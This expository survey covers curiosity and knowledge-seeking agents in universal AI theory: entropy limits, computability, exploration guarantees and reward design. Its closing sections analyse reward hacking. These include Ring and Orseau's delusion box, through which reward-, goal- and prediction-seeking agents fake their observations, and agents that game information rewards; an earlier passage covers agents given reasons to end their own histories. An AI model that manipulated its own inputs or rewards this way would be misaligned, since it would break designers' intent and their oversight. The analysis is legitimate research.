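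Total expected information gain can't exceed the prior's entropy, in random or deterministic environments, because the gains telescope. For the three levers, the limit is 1 bit. The limit applies to the average, so an agent can learn more in a particular case. Suppose an agent thinks a building is equally likely to be empty or to contain one of 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely books. The prior's entropy is 1 + 50 = 51 bits, but an agent that finds a book there can expect to learn another 100 bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that one step can change the expected gain by any amount.

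### A prior with infinite entropy

AIXI's prior, which gives each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), has infinite entropy. For any n, there are 2ⁿ environments that show a preset sequence of n bits, whatever the agent does, and then show only zeros. A program for one of them can consist of the n bits and a header that encodes n and the instructions for using the bits. If n is a round number such as 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the header can be short. If it takes 100 bits, each of these environments has a weight of at least 2^(−n−100), so together they have a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Identifying one of them takes about n bits, so this group alone adds about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁹⁰⁰ bits to the entropy. Much larger values of n also have short descriptions, and they add much more, so the entropy has no limit.

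These sequences appear whatever the agent does. Over an unlimited future without discounting, every policy therefore has infinite expected information gain, even one that repeats the same action forever. The objective then ranks no policy above any other.

*The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) proves the corresponding result for finite strings of bits, that the sum of K(s) · 2^(−K(s)) over all strings s is infinite. If the sum were finite, one could scale its terms down to get weights that sum to at most 1 and that a computer can approximate from below. Up to a constant factor, the weights 2^(−K(s)) are at least as large as any other such weights, so K(s) would be below some fixed number for every string. This is impossible because there are infinitely many strings, and only finitely many have descriptions shorter than any given length.

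*Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves that the entropy is also infinite for a version of the distribution that limits the programs' running time, so the infinite entropy does not depend on K being uncomputable.

One remedy is a prior that penalizes complexity slightly more. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, use weights proportional to

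2^(−K(ν)(1+ε))

with ε greater than zero. The entropy now depends on the sum of K · 2^(−εK) · 2^(−K) over all environments. The factor K · 2^(−εK) never exceeds about 0.53/ε, and the terms 2^(−K) add up to at most 1, so the sum is finite. With ε = 0.01 it is at most 53. The price is a stronger bias towards simplicity. An environment that needs 1,000 more bits than another loses a further factor of about 1,000 in weight, in addition to the factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ that it loses under AIXI's prior.

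A finite horizon also keeps the objective finite, whatever the prior. The agent's expected information gain is at most its expected surprise, which at each step is at most the logarithm of the number of possible observations. With one-bit observations, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead can expect to gain at most 100 bits. Discounting by a factor of 0.9 per step limits the total to 10 bits.

A horizon or a discount factor also keeps the Shannon agent's expected total finite. A different prior does not, because the agent would still gain one bit from each pull of the noise lever. But a horizon or a discount factor changes the agent's goal by giving less weight to what it learns later, while Cohen and colleagues' prior changes only its initial beliefs.

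### Total compression progress

Compression progress has no general limit like the entropy of the prior. If C(p, h) is the length of the history h under the compressor p, rearranging the rewards for the first T steps gives

total progress = C(p₀, h₀) + Σₜ [C(pₜ, hₜ₊₁) − C(pₜ, hₜ)] − C(p_T, h_T)

The first term is the length of the initial description, the sum is the number of bits needed to encode the new observations when they arrived, and the last term is the length of the final description. For the earlier repeating pattern, this gives 1 + 64 − 15 = 50 bits.

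If no new observation adds more than b bits to the description, total progress over T observations is at most the length of the initial description plus bT. This bound grows with time, and an agent can keep making progress at a steady rate. With Schmidhuber's red boxes, the agent would make progress forever if there were always another box with a new pattern. An infinite total seems reasonable there, because the agent always has something left to learn. It is not reasonable in Viteri and colleagues' first description language, where the compressor only keeps replacing its copy of the history.

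If losses are never negative, Mittal and Gupta's hidden test provides a fixed limit, which is the model's starting loss. For Schmidhuber's original reward, discounting is enough to make the total finite. An update can save at most the length of the current description, which grows at most linearly with time, while the discount weights shrink exponentially.

### When no policy is best

Even if all values are finite, there may be no best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, the agent can collect a reward only once, and collecting it at step t gives 1 − 1/t. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

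The same problem can arise for information gain. Suppose the secret lever breaks after one pull. Pulling it at step t reveals the secret bit with probability 1 − 1/t and otherwise shows a blank, so the expected gain is 1 − 1/t bits. Every policy has a finite value because the prior has 1 bit of entropy, but none is optimal because a later pull always has a higher expected gain. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best time to pull is step 4. An agent with Ring and Orseau's moving target date would always plan to pull just before that date, so it would never pull.

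Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which lets them prove that an optimal policy exists. A utility function is continuous if a long enough beginning of any infinite history determines its utility as precisely as one likes. Undiscounted information gain is not continuous in the example, because an agent that has not yet pulled the lever may still gain a whole bit or nothing, however long it has waited.

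With discounting, the Square utility is well defined and finite because its value at each step stays between −1 and 0. This is less obvious for the Shannon utility, because a single observation can be arbitrarily surprising. It is also finite if the class of candidate environments includes one in which all observations are always equally likely, as AIXI's class does. For example, if observations are single bits and this environment has a prior weight of 1/1024, then ξ(h) is at least 2^(−n−10) for every history of n steps, so the total surprise is at most n + 10 bits. The discount weights shrink much faster than this bound grows, so the far future makes almost no difference to the utility. Discounted information gain is then finite too, because an observation's information gain can't exceed its surprise.

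### Missing probability

So far, the probabilities forecast for the next observation have added up to one. AIXI's mixture is a semimeasure, so its probabilities can add up to less than one. The mixture includes programs that produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another, because no algorithm can identify and remove all of them. As a result, some of the mixture's probability is not assigned to any next observation.

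Leike and Hutter illustrate the trouble this causes with two equally likely environments and two actions, called "test" and "idle" here. After either action, the environment may end without showing anything.

| Action | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 with probability 0.1 | 1 with probability 0.1 | 0.05 for 0 and 0.05 for 1 |
| Idle | 0 with probability 0.5 | 0 with probability 0.5 | 0.5 for 0 |

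Only the test can tell the agent which environment it is in. Each of the test's two possible results has probability 0.05, and idling produces a 0 with probability 0.5. An entropy-seeking agent that puts these probabilities directly into the entropy formula values the test at 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 20, or about 0.432, and idling at 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 0.5, so it idles and learns nothing. When it then sees a 0, the only observation possible after idling, it counts one bit of surprise because the probability of seeing anything at all was only 0.5.

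Solomonoff's normalisation removes the missing probability by dividing the probabilities in each forecast by their sum. After the test, 0 and 1 each have probability 1/2, so the entropy is 1 bit. After idling, 0 has probability 1, so the entropy is 0 bits. The agent now chooses the test. Leike and Hutter note that the normalised mixture predicts just as well as the original, because it never gives a history a lower probability than the original does.

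However, the normalised values hold only if the environment continues. An information-seeker that used them would value the test at 1 bit and prefer it to the worn copy of the secret lever, which is worth 0.53 bits. But the test has a 90% chance of ending the environment. If the agent treats that ending as a possible result, the test is worth only 0.1 bits, and idling is still worth nothing.

The choice of which probabilities to normalise also matters. Leike and Hutter's formula for the information-seeking agent normalises the mixture but not the individual environments. In this example, it gives about −0.23 bits for the test and −0.5 for idling. The agent would still prefer the test to idling, but a third action that always shows 0 would be worth 0 bits and beat both, although it teaches the agent nothing. The error disappears if one normalises both sets of probabilities or neither. *Nonparametric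 General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's later thesis, avoids the issue by assuming the mixture has no missing probability.

### Death or ignorance

Normalising is not the only option. Wyeth and Hutter discuss two ways to interpret missing probability.

On the first reading, missing probability is the chance that the history ends, which researchers often call death. The designer then has to assign utilities to finite histories as well as infinite ones. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, on this reading, each semimeasure matches exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, so the agent can calculate expected utility in the usual way.

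On the second reading, missing probability represents ignorance. The history continues, but the agent has not assigned that probability to any particular continuation. Each way of distributing it gives a complete forecast. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which here equals the policy's lowest expected utility across these forecasts.

The readings can lead a knowledge-seeker to opposite choices. The table shows the value of each action in Leike and Hutter's example, assuming that the agent's utility is the surprise of the next observation and that a history that ends without another observation is worth zero.

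| Forecast used to measure surprise | Missing probability | Test | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Death | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| Original | Ignorance, worst case | 4.32 | 1 |
| Normalised | Death | 0.1 | 0 |
| Normalised | Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the test is worth 4.32 bits because some observation must arrive, and either one would have had a probability of 0.05. The agent idles only in the first row. An agent can therefore allow for the possibility of death without making Leike and Hutter's mistake, as long as it measures surprise with the normalised forecast.

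Death causes a different problem for the Square agent that sums −ξ(o | ha) over steps. This utility is never positive, so if nothing counts after death, the agent has a reason to end its history to avoid further negative utility. Wyeth and Hutter cite work by Jarryd Martin and colleagues on suicidal behaviour in agents with negative rewards. Using 1 − ξ(o | ha) instead would give the agent a reason to survive, although the two utilities lead to the same choices when histories never end. On the worst-case reading, adding 1 to every step's utility makes no difference because the history always continues, and the agent evaluates the missing probability as if it led to a future in which it could predict everything.

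Information gain is never negative, so an information-seeker has no such reason to end its history. If its later gains can fall to zero, the readings are nearly equivalent for this agent, because its worst continuation is one in which it learns nothing more.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The first point seems especially important for a knowledge-seeker because missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output. An agent that treats it as death may avoid informative actions for reasons unrelated to any danger in its environment.

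### How far from computable

Nobody can run these agents exactly, but some are easier to approximate than others. A quantity is computable if a program can calculate it to any desired accuracy and then stop. It is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer so that it approaches the right one, even though nobody can tell how close the current answer is. Leike and Hutter argue that any useful ideal should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot even approach one that isn't.

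A computer could reach the next level by the same kind of endless revision if it also had an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. The level after that would require a stronger oracle, which does the same for programs that use the first one. The table gives the known results for the Shannon agent and KL-KSA. A policy is nearly optimal if its value is always within some fixed margin of the best.

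| | Best achievable value | Nearly optimal policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | Limit computable | Limit computable | Needs the first oracle |
| Unlimited future with discounting | Needs the first oracle | Needs the first oracle | Needs the stronger oracle |

Exact optimality is harder because two actions may have exactly the same value. Better and better estimates will never show that the values are equal, so the program may keep switching between the actions. Allowing a small margin of error removes the need to settle such ties.

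Discounting over an unlimited future adds a level because entropy can fall as well as rise as the agent looks further ahead. The proof for reward-maximisers does not work for knowledge-seekers because it relies on non-negative rewards, for which looking further ahead can only raise the estimated value. A finite horizon is therefore the better choice for a designer who wants an agent that an ordinary computer can approximate.

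All entries in the table are upper bounds, so a better method might lower them. Leike and Hutter leave open whether this is possible for optimal policies with a finite horizon, but they expect it is not.

Wyeth and Hutter obtain a better result for some agents that assume the worst about missing probability. A program can approximate the best achievable value from below, with estimates that never fall. Their theorem requires a utility function that a program can also approximate from below. A program can approximate AIXI's mixture ξ(h) from below, so it can approximate −ξ(h) and −log₂ ξ(h) only from above. The theorem therefore does not cover the Square and Shannon utilities in this form.

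## Does the agent keep exploring?

Orseau turned to knowledge-seeking partly because AIXI can permanently stop exploring before trying a better option. AIXI values information only for the reward it may bring, so it skips any test that it expects to lose more reward than the information would gain.

Suppose lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, and lever B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and assigns a 5% probability to B giving 1. If B gives 1, an agent that tries it gets 0.5 more than A would give, now and at every later step, which is worth 5 after discounting. If B gives 0, the agent loses 0.5 by trying it once. The expected gain from trying B is 0.05 × 5 − 0.95 × 0.5, or about −0.23, so the agent pulls A. The agent learns nothing about B from pulling A, so it makes the same choice at every later step. If B does give 1,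 the agent misses half the available reward forever. It would have tried B only if it had assigned that case a probability above 1/11.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI, whose prior covers every computable environment, would eventually do as well on average as an agent that knew the true environment. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* refuted this, and its result covers agents with infinite horizons and any prior fixed in advance. According to Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

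A small change to the levers shows how such an argument can work. Suppose B pays 0 at first but may start paying 1 forever from some unknown step T. Each value of T is a separate candidate environment, and in one further candidate B never pays. The weights sum to one, so all the late dates together have very little weight. A failed test rules out every date up to that point. If the agent kept testing forever without success, the probability that B would ever pay would eventually drop below 1/11, and any further test would lose more expected reward than it gained. So if B never pays, the agent must eventually stop testing. If B instead starts paying one step after that last test, the agent has seen the same history, so it also stops testing and never discovers that B pays.

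If the prior assigns probability 1/2 to B never giving a reward, 1/4 to T = 1, 1/8 to T = 2 and so on, then after a failed test at step 4 the probability that B will ever give a reward is 1/17, and the agent never tests B again. A different prior would only change when the last test happens.

Some priors are much worse. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that an unlucky or adversarial prior makes AIXI misbehave drastically. For example, suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step by repeating one action and is 99% sure that any other action would end all reward forever. Repeating the action is worth 1 in total. Even if the remaining 1% is a chance of earning 1 at every step, switching is worth only 0.1, so the agent never switches and never learns that its belief is false.

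### Optimal in the limit

Lattimore and Hutter define two standards for an agent that has to learn its environment. Let V*(hₜ) be the best value any policy could achieve in the true environment after t steps, and let V^π(hₜ) be the value of the agent's own policy. They divide both values by the total discount weight of the remaining future, so the gap between them does not shrink just because later rewards count for less. An agent that earns 0.5 at every step therefore always has a value of 0.5.

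A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class,

V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap goes to zero:

(1/n) · Σₜ [V*(hₜ) − V^π(hₜ)] → 0 as n → ∞

where the sum runs over the first n steps. The weak standard allows serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of the time. Suppose B never pays and an agent tests it at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, each test lowers the agent's value by 0.05 at that step, so the gap never settles at zero. But the agent makes only ten tests in its first 1,000 steps, and the average gap disappears. (Both standards also count an agent as optimal once it has fallen into a trap from which no policy could escape.)

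Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, whatever computable discount function it uses. Suppose again that A pays 0.5, B pays 0 and the discount factor is 0.9. Pulling B three times in a row lowers the value at the start of the run to at most 0.36, so a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making such runs. Now suppose the environment changes from that point on, so that B pays 1 from the third consecutive pull onward. The policy never pulls B three times in a row, so it never receives the new reward. Its value stays at 0.5 or below, while the best policy's is 0.81.

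This proof requires a definite step after which the policy makes no more long runs. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a random policy may have no such step. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, that probability goes to zero, but the agent still explores infinitely often.

No computable deterministic policy meets even the weak standard in this class, because a computable environment can simulate the policy and give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy will output. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for geometric discounting, but it is not computable.

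### What a knowledge-seeker is sure to learn

Orseau proved in 2011 that, for a class of horizon functions, his knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal compared with an agent that knows the environment and has the same utility function. This does not contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem, which concerns rewards supplied by the environment. An environment can introduce a new reward at any time, but the total surprise available to the knowledge-seeker in a deterministic environment has a fixed limit.

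That limit suggests why the agent keeps exploring. Suppose the agent could still learn a substantial amount about the true environment from some plan within its horizon. In the deterministic case, the true environment never loses weight, so the agent cannot dismiss the plan as worthless, and it has no other goal that could outweigh learning. It therefore carries out this plan or one that it expects to be more informative. Each such experiment rules out at least a minimum share of the remaining false candidates, so the agent can run only a limited number of these experiments. After that, it can learn little more from any plan within its horizon.

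The sketch assumes that the agent carries out its plans, which is one reason the horizon function matters. If the target date keeps moving forward, the agent may postpone an experiment forever.

For KL-KSA, which also handles random environments, Orseau and colleagues show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The value function gives a short way to see why this is plausible. The value of a policy π is a weighted sum of divergences, one for each candidate, and none of them is negative. The sum is therefore at least as large as the true environment's own term:

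V(π | h) ≥ w(μ | h) · KL(μ^π ‖ ξ^π)

KL-KSA always follows the policy with the highest value. If the prior has finite entropy, the total information the agent can expect to gain is finite, so the highest value over a fixed number of steps ahead must go to zero. The left side therefore goes to zero for every policy. Unless the weight of the true environment also goes to zero, the divergence on the right must go to zero too, so the agent's forecasts become accurate for every policy, including those it has never followed.

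Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the weight w(μ | h) on the true environment μ does not go to zero. In that environment, the expected value of 1/w(μ | h) never rises. If the weight starts at 1%, this expected value stays at or below 100, so the chance that the weight ever falls below 0.01% is at most 1%.

In the example with levers A and B, an agent that is 95% sure that B is bad can expect about 0.29 bits of information from pulling B and none from pulling A. KL-KSA therefore pulls B first, while AIXI never pulls it. If B may start giving rewards at an unknown time, a KL-KSA agent that plans one step ahead keeps pulling it. After nine failures, the agent expects only 0.011 bits from the tenth pull, but it still expects none from A.

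These theorems show that the forecasts eventually become accurate, but they give no useful limit on how long an agent might remain badly wrong about something it has not yet tried. They also require the true environment to be among the candidates.

### When nothing is left to learn

Once a knowledge-seeker has identified its environment, every action has the same value, so its definition does not determine which one it takes next. In Aslanides's maze, KL-KSA moved at random. An implementation that broke ties by choosing the first action on its list would repeat that action forever.

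Whether this is a defect depends on what the agent is for. A designer who wants a good model of some environment loses nothing if the agent becomes indifferent after building it, and can then use the model for a task. The outcome is more awkward for Orseau, because he presented his agent as completely autonomous, with no need for a teacher to give it goals, yet it has no goal left once it has satisfied its curiosity.

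If the class of candidate environments is large enough, the agent never runs out of things to learn. The class always includes an environment in which lever B starts paying out later, so one more pull still has a positive expected information gain. An ideal agent takes the action with the highest value, however small the differences, so it will pursue a millionth of a bit as consistently as it pursued the first bit. It could keep checking forever whether old results still hold. A real planner estimates values from a limited number of simulated futures, so the differences between actions soon become smaller than its errors, and its behaviour would then look random.

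### Experiments that take too long

An agent can also fail to learn things because it does not look far enough ahead. Suppose an experiment reveals nothing for nine steps and then 10 bits on the tenth. The agent could instead turn over cards from a large stack, one per step. It is 89% sure that each card is red rather than black, so each card provides about half a bit. The agent would learn twice as much from ten steps of the experiment as from ten cards.

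If the agent looks at most nine steps ahead, the ten-step experiment is worth nothing to it, so it turns over cards instead. At the next step its horizon has moved forward by one, but the experiment would still take ten steps from there. When the cards run out, the experiment still appears worthless, so the agent will complete it only by accident.

Discounting has a milder effect. The table compares the discounted value, in bits, of the two ways to spend the next ten steps.

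| Discount factor | Slow experiment | Ten cards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 0.9 | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| 0.8 | 1.34 | 2.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

With a discount factor below about 0.87, the agent prefers the cards. But the experiment always has some value, so the agent starts it once it has finished the cards. Steep discounting delays slow experiments for as long as quicker ones are available, while a short horizon can rule them out permanently.

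Lattimore and Hutter allow the horizon to grow, and note that people generally become less short-sighted as they get older. One of their discount functions gives step k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)), so an agent at step 1,000 puts half its remaining weight on what happens after step 2,000. They prove that no policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal for reward under this function. Such an agent would have to keep spending a fixed share of its life on tests to rule out a reward that appears only after a test as long as its horizon, and those tests would lower its average value.

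### Reward-seekers that explore for information

Most designers want an agent to do something useful as well as learn. Two agents keep reward as the goal and use expected information gain only to decide when to explore.

The first is BayesExp, from Lattimore and Hutter's *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2014). It normally follows AIXI's policy, but when the information it could gain rises above a threshold, it explores for the length of its effective horizon. The threshold falls over time. In the slow experiment example, exploring for that long lets the agent finish the experiment. Lattimore and Hutter prove bounds on how many steps the agent spends following a policy that is worse than the best by more than a chosen margin. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, and BayesExp adapts to easier environments. It is also the basis for a weakly optimal agent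 that Leike and Hutter prove to be limit computable, which means an ordinary computer can at least approach it.

The second agent is Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019. At each step it considers "expeditions" of every length m. An expedition is a plan for m steps that maximises the information the agent expects to gain by the end. The probability of taking the next action of an expedition is

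min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η · V_IG }

where V_IG is the expected gain of the whole expedition, measured from its start, and η is a positive constant. When Inq is not exploring, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. The first term in the formula keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one, and the second makes Inq explore less as it has less to learn.

With η = 1 and a 5% belief that lever B is good, a one-step expedition has an expected information gain of 0.29 bits, so Inq tries B with a probability of at least 29% at every step until it knows the answer. The case is harder if B may become good at an unknown time. If a test fails at step 20, the probability that B will ever become good falls to about one in a million. While the agent stays away from B, the expected gain from another test levels off at about 0.00002 bits, so one-step expeditions alone make Inq try B about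 once every 49,000 steps. Inq loses almost nothing by testing this rarely, and it still eventually finds out whether B has become good.

Long expeditions are much rarer, because Inq does not commit to finishing them and must choose each step separately. It takes each step of a three-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/36, so it completes the expedition with a probability of at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because if an agent committed to long expeditions, its value would repeatedly drop sharply, and it would not be strongly optimal.

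They prove that Inq's value approaches the best achievable value with probability one in every computable environment, including random ones. The proof assumes that the true environment has positive prior weight, that the prior has finite entropy, and that the agent's horizon is bounded, so it does not become ever more farsighted. Under these assumptions, there is only a finite amount of information to gain. Inq always has some chance of completing any useful expedition, so an expedition that stayed informative would keep producing information without limit. Every exploration probability therefore goes to zero. The expeditions are the most informative plans of their length, so once they yield little information, every other plan of that length does too. Inq then predicts the results of all its options almost perfectly and chooses well, and exploration rarely interrupts it.

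The proof also bounds how slow this could be. For one-step expeditions, the expected sum over all time of the squared exploration probabilities is at most η times the prior's entropy, divided by the true environment's prior weight. With 1,000 equally likely environments and η = 1, this is about 10,000. The expected number of steps with an exploration probability of 10% or more is then at most about a million. The actual number may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

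Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) compares Inq's guarantee with those of BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one.

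| Agent | What triggers exploration | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Expected information gain above a threshold | Average gap goes to zero (weak) |
| Thompson sampling | Drawing an environment that calls for different actions | Expected gap goes to zero |
| Inq | Chance, in proportion to expected information gain | Gap goes to zero with probability one (strong) |

Cohen and colleagues tested all three agents in Aslanides's maze software, again with a single dispenser. On a 10-by-10 grid, averaged over 50 runs, the agents performed about equally well. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp again performed about equally well, and both did better than Thompson sampling. A Thompson agent moves at random when it draws an environment whose dispenser is too far away for its planner to reach, while the other two always have a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tiles. Catt writes that Inq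 outperformed other asymptotically optimal agents, but in these runs it only roughly matched BayesExp.

The runs also provide little evidence about the theorem. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99 but planned only six steps ahead, which covers about 6% of the total discount weight. As the authors remark, exploring a grid well just means visiting new places, so an agent can do well without the long expeditions on which Inq's guarantee depends.

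### Novelty and information in learned models

All of these agents start with a list of candidate environments, but *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared curiosity rewards in agents that had to build their own model. Their grid world contained walls, ice where movements had random results, and lava that ended the episode. One agent counted transitions between known positions. The other used DreamerV3, a system that learns a compact description of its situation from images and predicts how that description will change.

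The novelty reward was −log of the fraction of time the agent had spent in the current state so far. Unlike information gain, this reward never runs out. An agent that divides its time equally among 100 states earns about 6.6 bits per step forever, even if it knows exactly what every action does. The third reward was empowerment, or control over what happens next.

Over 10,000 steps and five runs, the counting agent discovered the most states when its reward was information gain, although it often slipped from the ice into the lava. When its reward was empowerment alone, it stayed where it started. The sum of the two rewards gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

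When the agent had a learned model, training it on novelty produced the least varied observations and actions. Mantiuk and colleagues explain that the model kept changing a few details of its own descriptions, so familiar places still counted as new and the agent went back and forth between them. Counting visits depends on how well the learner tells states apart, and this learner could produce new states without going anywhere. Even so, agents trained on either novelty or information gain did well when the researchers later gave them a task in new deterministic layouts.

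Information gain did worse where walls moved at random. The agent watched the walls and rarely reached the goal. Mantiuk and colleagues regard this as contrary to theory, but the reward they used with the learned model measured how much an image changed the model's description of the current state from the one it had predicted, which is not what KL-KSA maximises. A wall that moves at random changes that description every time, however well the agent knows the odds. The theorems about curiosity running out concern information about the laws of the environment, so they give no reason to expect this agent ever to lose interest in the walls.

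## Can the agent produce its own curiosity reward?

An agent with some control over its surroundings can often earn its reward in ways the designer did not intend. Ring and Orseau give the example of a robot that is meant to explore and is rewarded for moving forward without hitting obstacles. It can earn the maximum reward by driving in circles. An agent that can change its own observations can earn unintended reward even more easily, because every utility function on histories depends on what the agent observes.

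### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model this possibility with a device they call the delusion box, which sits between the environment and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives

o = d(oᵉ)

The agent chooses d through its actions, each of which combines a program for the box with an ordinary action for the inner environment. At first the box passes on every observation unchanged. The agent can then write a program that alters part of each observation, or one that ignores the inner environment and always shows the same picture. For simplicity, Ring and Orseau assume that the inner environment cannot read the program, so using the box changes only what the agent sees.

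They ask which of four agents would use the box. All four choose their actions by the same recursion but differ in their utility functions and, in some cases, their horizons.

The reward-seeker receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. It may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, where the last term generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

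P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If r̄ is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, and if r̄ is 0.9, it is about 0.91. The threshold drops to r̄ under the less generous assumption that the agent expects r̄ whether or not the box exists, and gets nothing when it tries to use a box that isn't there. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as the argument requires.

The goal-seeker gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal is to see the view from a summit, which takes ten steps on foot and one step with the box. The box is better when P exceeds 2⁻⁹, or 1/512.

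The prediction-seeker gets utility 1 for every correct prediction. Each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so an agent in an environment with prior weight w makes at most about log₂(1/w) errors. Suppose the environments that contain a box have a total weight of 1/8, and the true environment has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The agent can be confident that there is a box after about three errors, but learning which environment it is in could take a hundred. It therefore programs the box to show something predictable and avoids the remaining errors.

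The knowledge-seeker wants the surviving prior weight ξ(h) to be as small as possible. If its program ignores the inner environment, every candidate with a box predicts the same output, so watching that output can never rule any of them out, and the surviving weight stays at 1/8 or more. The agent could reduce that weight to 2⁻¹⁰⁰ by observing the inner environment, so it has a reason to leave the box alone.

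Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeker behaves as designed, and that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Their case is less complete than this suggests. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems with proofs. They claim only that the knowledge-seeker will not *consistently* use the box, and they argue this only for the benchmark agent that already knows its true environment, though they expect the learning agent to behave similarly. The agent's preference against using the box also lasts only until it has learned all it can about the inner environment, after which it is indifferent.

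### Why a familiar box teaches nothing

Orseau told MIRI that an agent cannot fake knowledge, because it already knows what it would put into the environment. He suspected that knowledge-seeking may be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

KL-KSA's value function, a weighted sum of the candidates' divergences from the mixture, shows the reason more exactly. If every candidate assigns the same probabilities to the next observation, so does the mixture, and every divergence is zero. The agent therefore gets no value from the echo lever or from a box that it has programmed to show a fixed picture.

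A learning agent that knows how the box works never needs to use it. For any plan that uses the box, the agent could instead leave it off, look at the raw observation, work out what the box would have shown, and choose its next action as the plan prescribes. Its record would then contain everything the original plan would have shown it, and perhaps more, so its expected information gain at any future date would be at least as high. The same holds for the Square and Shannon utilities of the whole history, because splitting a possible result into several less probable ones never lowers either value.

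Suppose the agent pulls the secret lever and sees the result through a box. If the box always shows 0, the pull is worth nothing. If the box passes on the bit unchanged or inverts it, the pull is worth 1 bit, since the agent can undo the inversion. An agent may use the box without deceiving itself, and it has no reason to use the box in a way that hides something it could still learn.

### Boxes the agent does not understand

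The argument assumes that the agent knows how the box works. Suppose instead that the box is wired either to show the bit the agent types or to invert it, and the agent considers both equally likely. The first use then gives the agent 1 bit of information, and later uses give it nothing. The agent earns this reward by manipulating its own observations, but it hasn't faked anything, because it has learned how the box is wired, which is a fact about the environment.

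Such a fact may still distract the agent from more important ones, as the carpet patterns did in an earlier example, but the box gives no more reward once the agent understands it.

Ring and Orseau's box cannot produce noise, since it only applies a function to what the inner environment sends. A box that could also flip coins would be a harder test. The Shannon agent would program it to pick each possible observation with equal probability. With 8-bit observations, this would earn 8 bits of surprise at every step, and no source in the inner environment could earn more on average. Orseau's argument that knowledge cannot be faked does not apply here, because the agent knows only the probability of each observation, not which one the box will show. Knowing the probabilities is enough to make the box worthless to KL-KSA if its candidates model the coin as random, but if they are all deterministic,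 each flip counts as knowledge.

The claim can also fail when the true environment is not among the candidates. Suppose the agent does not know that the echo lever repeats what it types. It starts with even odds on two candidates, one in which the lever shows 1 with probability 2/3 and one in which it shows 1 with probability 1/3, whatever the agent types. When the agent types 1 and sees 1, the weight of the first candidate rises to 2/3, and the divergence from the old belief to the new one is 0.082 bits. When it then types 0 and sees 0, the weight returns to 1/2, for another 0.085 bits. By alternating, the agent earns one sixth of a bit for every two pulls, with no limit. After 1,000 pulls it has earned about 83 bits, although it started with only 1 bit of uncertainty and has learned nothing.

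An ideal agent would not plan to do this, since it believes that its typing makes no difference. A separate controller that learns from the rewards it actually receives, like the one Storck and colleagues used, could discover this by trial and error. Rewarding the fall in entropy would prevent it, because the first pull lowers the entropy by 0.082 bits and the second raises it by the same amount, so the two rewards sum to zero.

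### Puzzles the agent sets for itself

Most practical learners are further from the ideal because they cannot compute everything their observations imply, which makes prediction error very easy to produce. Suppose a network predicts a bit, and the agent can put a copy of the network into the box. The box shows 1 whenever the network's prediction is 0.5 or lower, and 0 otherwise. The squared-error reward is then at least 0.125 at every step, even if the box always contains the latest version of the network. The network can do no better than predict 0.5 forever, so learning progress would soon fall to zero.

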